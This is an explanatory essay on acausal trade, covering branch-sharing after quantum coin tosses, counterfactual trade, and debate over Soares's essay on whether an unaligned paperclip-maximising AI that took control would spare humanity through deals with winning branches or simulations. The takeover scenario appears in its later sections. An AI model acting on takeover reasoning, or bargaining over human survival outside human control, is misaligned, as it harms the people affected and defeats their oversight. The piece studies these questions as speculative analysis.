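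When B builds its archive, A's becomes redundant. This changes how A's archive contributes to A's aims, but it doesn't physically change the archive. Similarly, when Socrates died in prison, his wife Xanthippe became a widow at that moment, wherever she was, and no signal had to reach her first. A and B are therefore still fully separate, and any deal between them is acausal in the strong sense.

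Some values of this sort are not far-fetched, such as concern for average happiness, which Treutlein's model leaves out. Creating people with a happiness of 5 raises the average if everyone else is at 4 and lowers it if everyone else is at 6.

The conflict is sharper if parties want to be unique. Suppose twenty separate civilisations each want to have the only monument of its kind. Building one takes no resources, but a second monument anywhere makes all of them worthless. If all the civilisations follow the same policy, each does best by building with probability 1/20. This is the Platonia dilemma without a sponsor or money. The civilisations are competing for uniqueness, which isn't a stock of resources that any of them can draw on.

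### Sharing after a coin toss

In the last case, one party ends up controlling everything. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a quantum coin toss decides whether A or B gets 100 units. If the many-worlds interpretation is correct, A wins in one branch and B wins in the other. In each branch, a party's utility is the square root of the units spent on its aims there. If the winner keeps everything, each party has a utility of 10 in one branch and 0 in the other, for an average of 5. If the winner always hands over half, each party has a utility of √50, or about 7.1, in both.

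The winner and loser in a branch can reach each other, so the winner can hand over 50 units, but the loser has nothing to give in return. The winner trades with the winner in the other branch, whom it can't contact. In the branch where A wins, it gives 50 units to the B there, and in the other branch the winning B gives 50 units to the A there.

The two winners are fully separate and can't transfer anything to each other, but each can make an ordinary transfer to somebody the other cares about. A strongly acausal deal can therefore include a change in who controls a resource. None of the other strongly acausal cases allows this, because the giver can't reach anyone who could receive the resource.

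A winner that shares gives up about 2.9 in its own branch, and its counterpart in the other branch gains 7.1 if the winner there shares too. If the winner cares about both branches equally, sharing is worthwhile when it raises the probability that the other winner shares by more than 41 percentage points. An ordinary evidential agent that cares only about its own branch would keep everything. An updateless agent might still share, because sharing looked best before the toss. Sharing has no benefit if every unit is worth the same, since each party then averages 50 whether the winners share or not.

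The parties could have got the same 7.1 each by signing a legally enforceable insurance contract before the toss. Acausal trade might substitute for such a contract when they had no chance to sign one.

A 2015 proposal called counterfactual trade extends the idea beyond coin tosses. In one scenario, agent A helps agent B. In another, B's close counterpart, B′, helps A's close counterpart, A′. These two acts form a trade if A cares about A′ and B′ cares about B. Each helper also has to think of the other's scenario, so the proposal focuses on scenarios that come readily to mind. That way, the agents don't have to search every possible world for partners.

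Some human conduct fits this pattern. Treating others as you would like them to treat you is roughly how you would act if you were trading with the people in a scenario where your positions were reversed. People may feel weaker obligations to distant strangers than to neighbours because they find it harder to imagine changing places with them. The proposal is only that this kind of trade could explain why people follow such rules.

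One critic objected that a counterfactual person doesn't exist, so this is trade with a figment of one's imagination. A defender gave two answers. The first is that in a large enough multiverse, the imagined partner exists somewhere. The second is that even if it doesn't, acting as though one were trading with it may be a manageable rule that leaves most people who follow it better off. The critic replied to the first answer that a partner who exists in another branch isn't counterfactual. This seems right, and it makes that version ordinary acausal trade. The second answer may justify a good habit, but nobody receives anything from a partner who doesn't exist.

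Another reader doubted that the reversed scenario always makes sense. He imagined a slaveowner in the early nineteenth century trying to picture a world in which he and one of his slaves had changed places. That world would have to be so different that neither would be the same person. The reply was that the other person only needs to hold some kind of power over the owner, not the owner's exact position. But if the scenario is harder to picture, each side will be less confident that it has a partner, so they will trade less.

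Soares doubts that people should rely on deals of this kind for their survival. Some people hope that if humanity built an AI that wanted only paperclips and lost control of it, the AI would still spare humanity a few stars. In one version of this hope, humans who kept control of their AI in other branches would make paperclips there in return. Soares answers that an agent which understands non-causal reasons for cooperating still cooperates only when it expects to get more paperclips by doing so, not out of general goodwill towards others who understand those reasons. It defects against a partner that would cooperate regardless, such as a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it.

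In the discussion of his essay, he added that the winning branches might be too rare. If humanity must win 75 fair coin tosses in a row to succeed, it succeeds in only one branch in about 4 × 10²². He estimated that if the AI values every bit of matter equally, humans in the winning branches would struggle to secure even one star for those in the losing branches, even by turning all their matter into paperclips.

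There may also be no winning branches nearby. Someone who gives humanity a 20% chance of success may be unsure about a result that is already nearly certain one way or the other, rather than believing that humanity succeeds in 20% of branches. In the coin example, this is like using the twentieth digit of π instead of the coin to decide who gets the units. The digit is the same in every branch, so there is no branch in which the loser won. An updateless agent might still share, because it would have agreed to do so before learning the digit. In a later discussion, one participant argued that everyone would want to make such a deal before thinking any further, since nobody yet knows who will win. The deal works only if the winner still honours it after looking up the digit.

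Soares also questioned whether humans would gain much. If the value humans get from resources is proportional to the amount they have, survivors who give up half a universe in one branch for half a universe in another are no better off than if they had kept their half for their own aims. He suspected that people value one big universe more than two small ones, though he was uncertain. One commenter strongly disagreed, saying that a tiny fraction of the universe would bring her utility close to its maximum. She would take a guaranteed utopia of 100 million people, including herself and those she loves, over a 1% chance of anything at all. Another commenter replied that she was confusing what she would enjoy with what it is good to have exist.

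The strongest reply seems to come from a review posted with the essay. The reviewer thinks that the essay defeats several weak arguments, but that it often discusses half the universe when the serious hope is for a far smaller share, between a millionth and a trillionth. A small share is much easier to get through trade. Suppose humans control 100 units in one branch and an AI controls 100 in another of equal weight. The AI values every unit equally, while human utility is the square root of the units in each branch. If humans give the AI 1.1 units in their branch and the AI gives humans 1 unit in its own, the AI gains 0.1 units overall. Humans lose less than 0.06 utility in their branch and gain 1 in the other, so both sides can benefit even if only one has diminishing returns.

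The exchange depends on how common each kind of branch is. If AI-controlled branches had a thousand times the weight of human-controlled ones, humans could trade their entire stock for at most a tenth of a unit in each AI-controlled branch. That might still be worth having if a tenth of a unit could keep everyone alive, so Soares's figure of 75 coin tosses matters more than his doubts about a half share.

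*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, a later reply to Soares, develops the same idea. Its author usually finds it simpler to describe the proposal in terms of simulations, in which the humans who succeed simulate AIs that might have defeated them. But the acausal trade framing is a useful reminder that to save Earth in a world where the AI wins, humans have to give planets to a simulated AI in a world where they win.

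The survivors would also have to decide which AIs to pay. Soares pointed out that perhaps 1% of branches contain paperclip makers, another 1% contain makers of giant gold obelisks, and so on, and that the survivors would have trouble working out what had killed their counterparts. One participant in the later debate suggested starting with a small group of branches that most winners would recognise as a natural starting point, such as those that split after the race to build advanced AI began. The winners in that group could then make deals with progressively wider groups. Starting with this group would help the survivors guess who their partners were, but they would still have to guess what each AI wanted and divide their payments among the possibilities.
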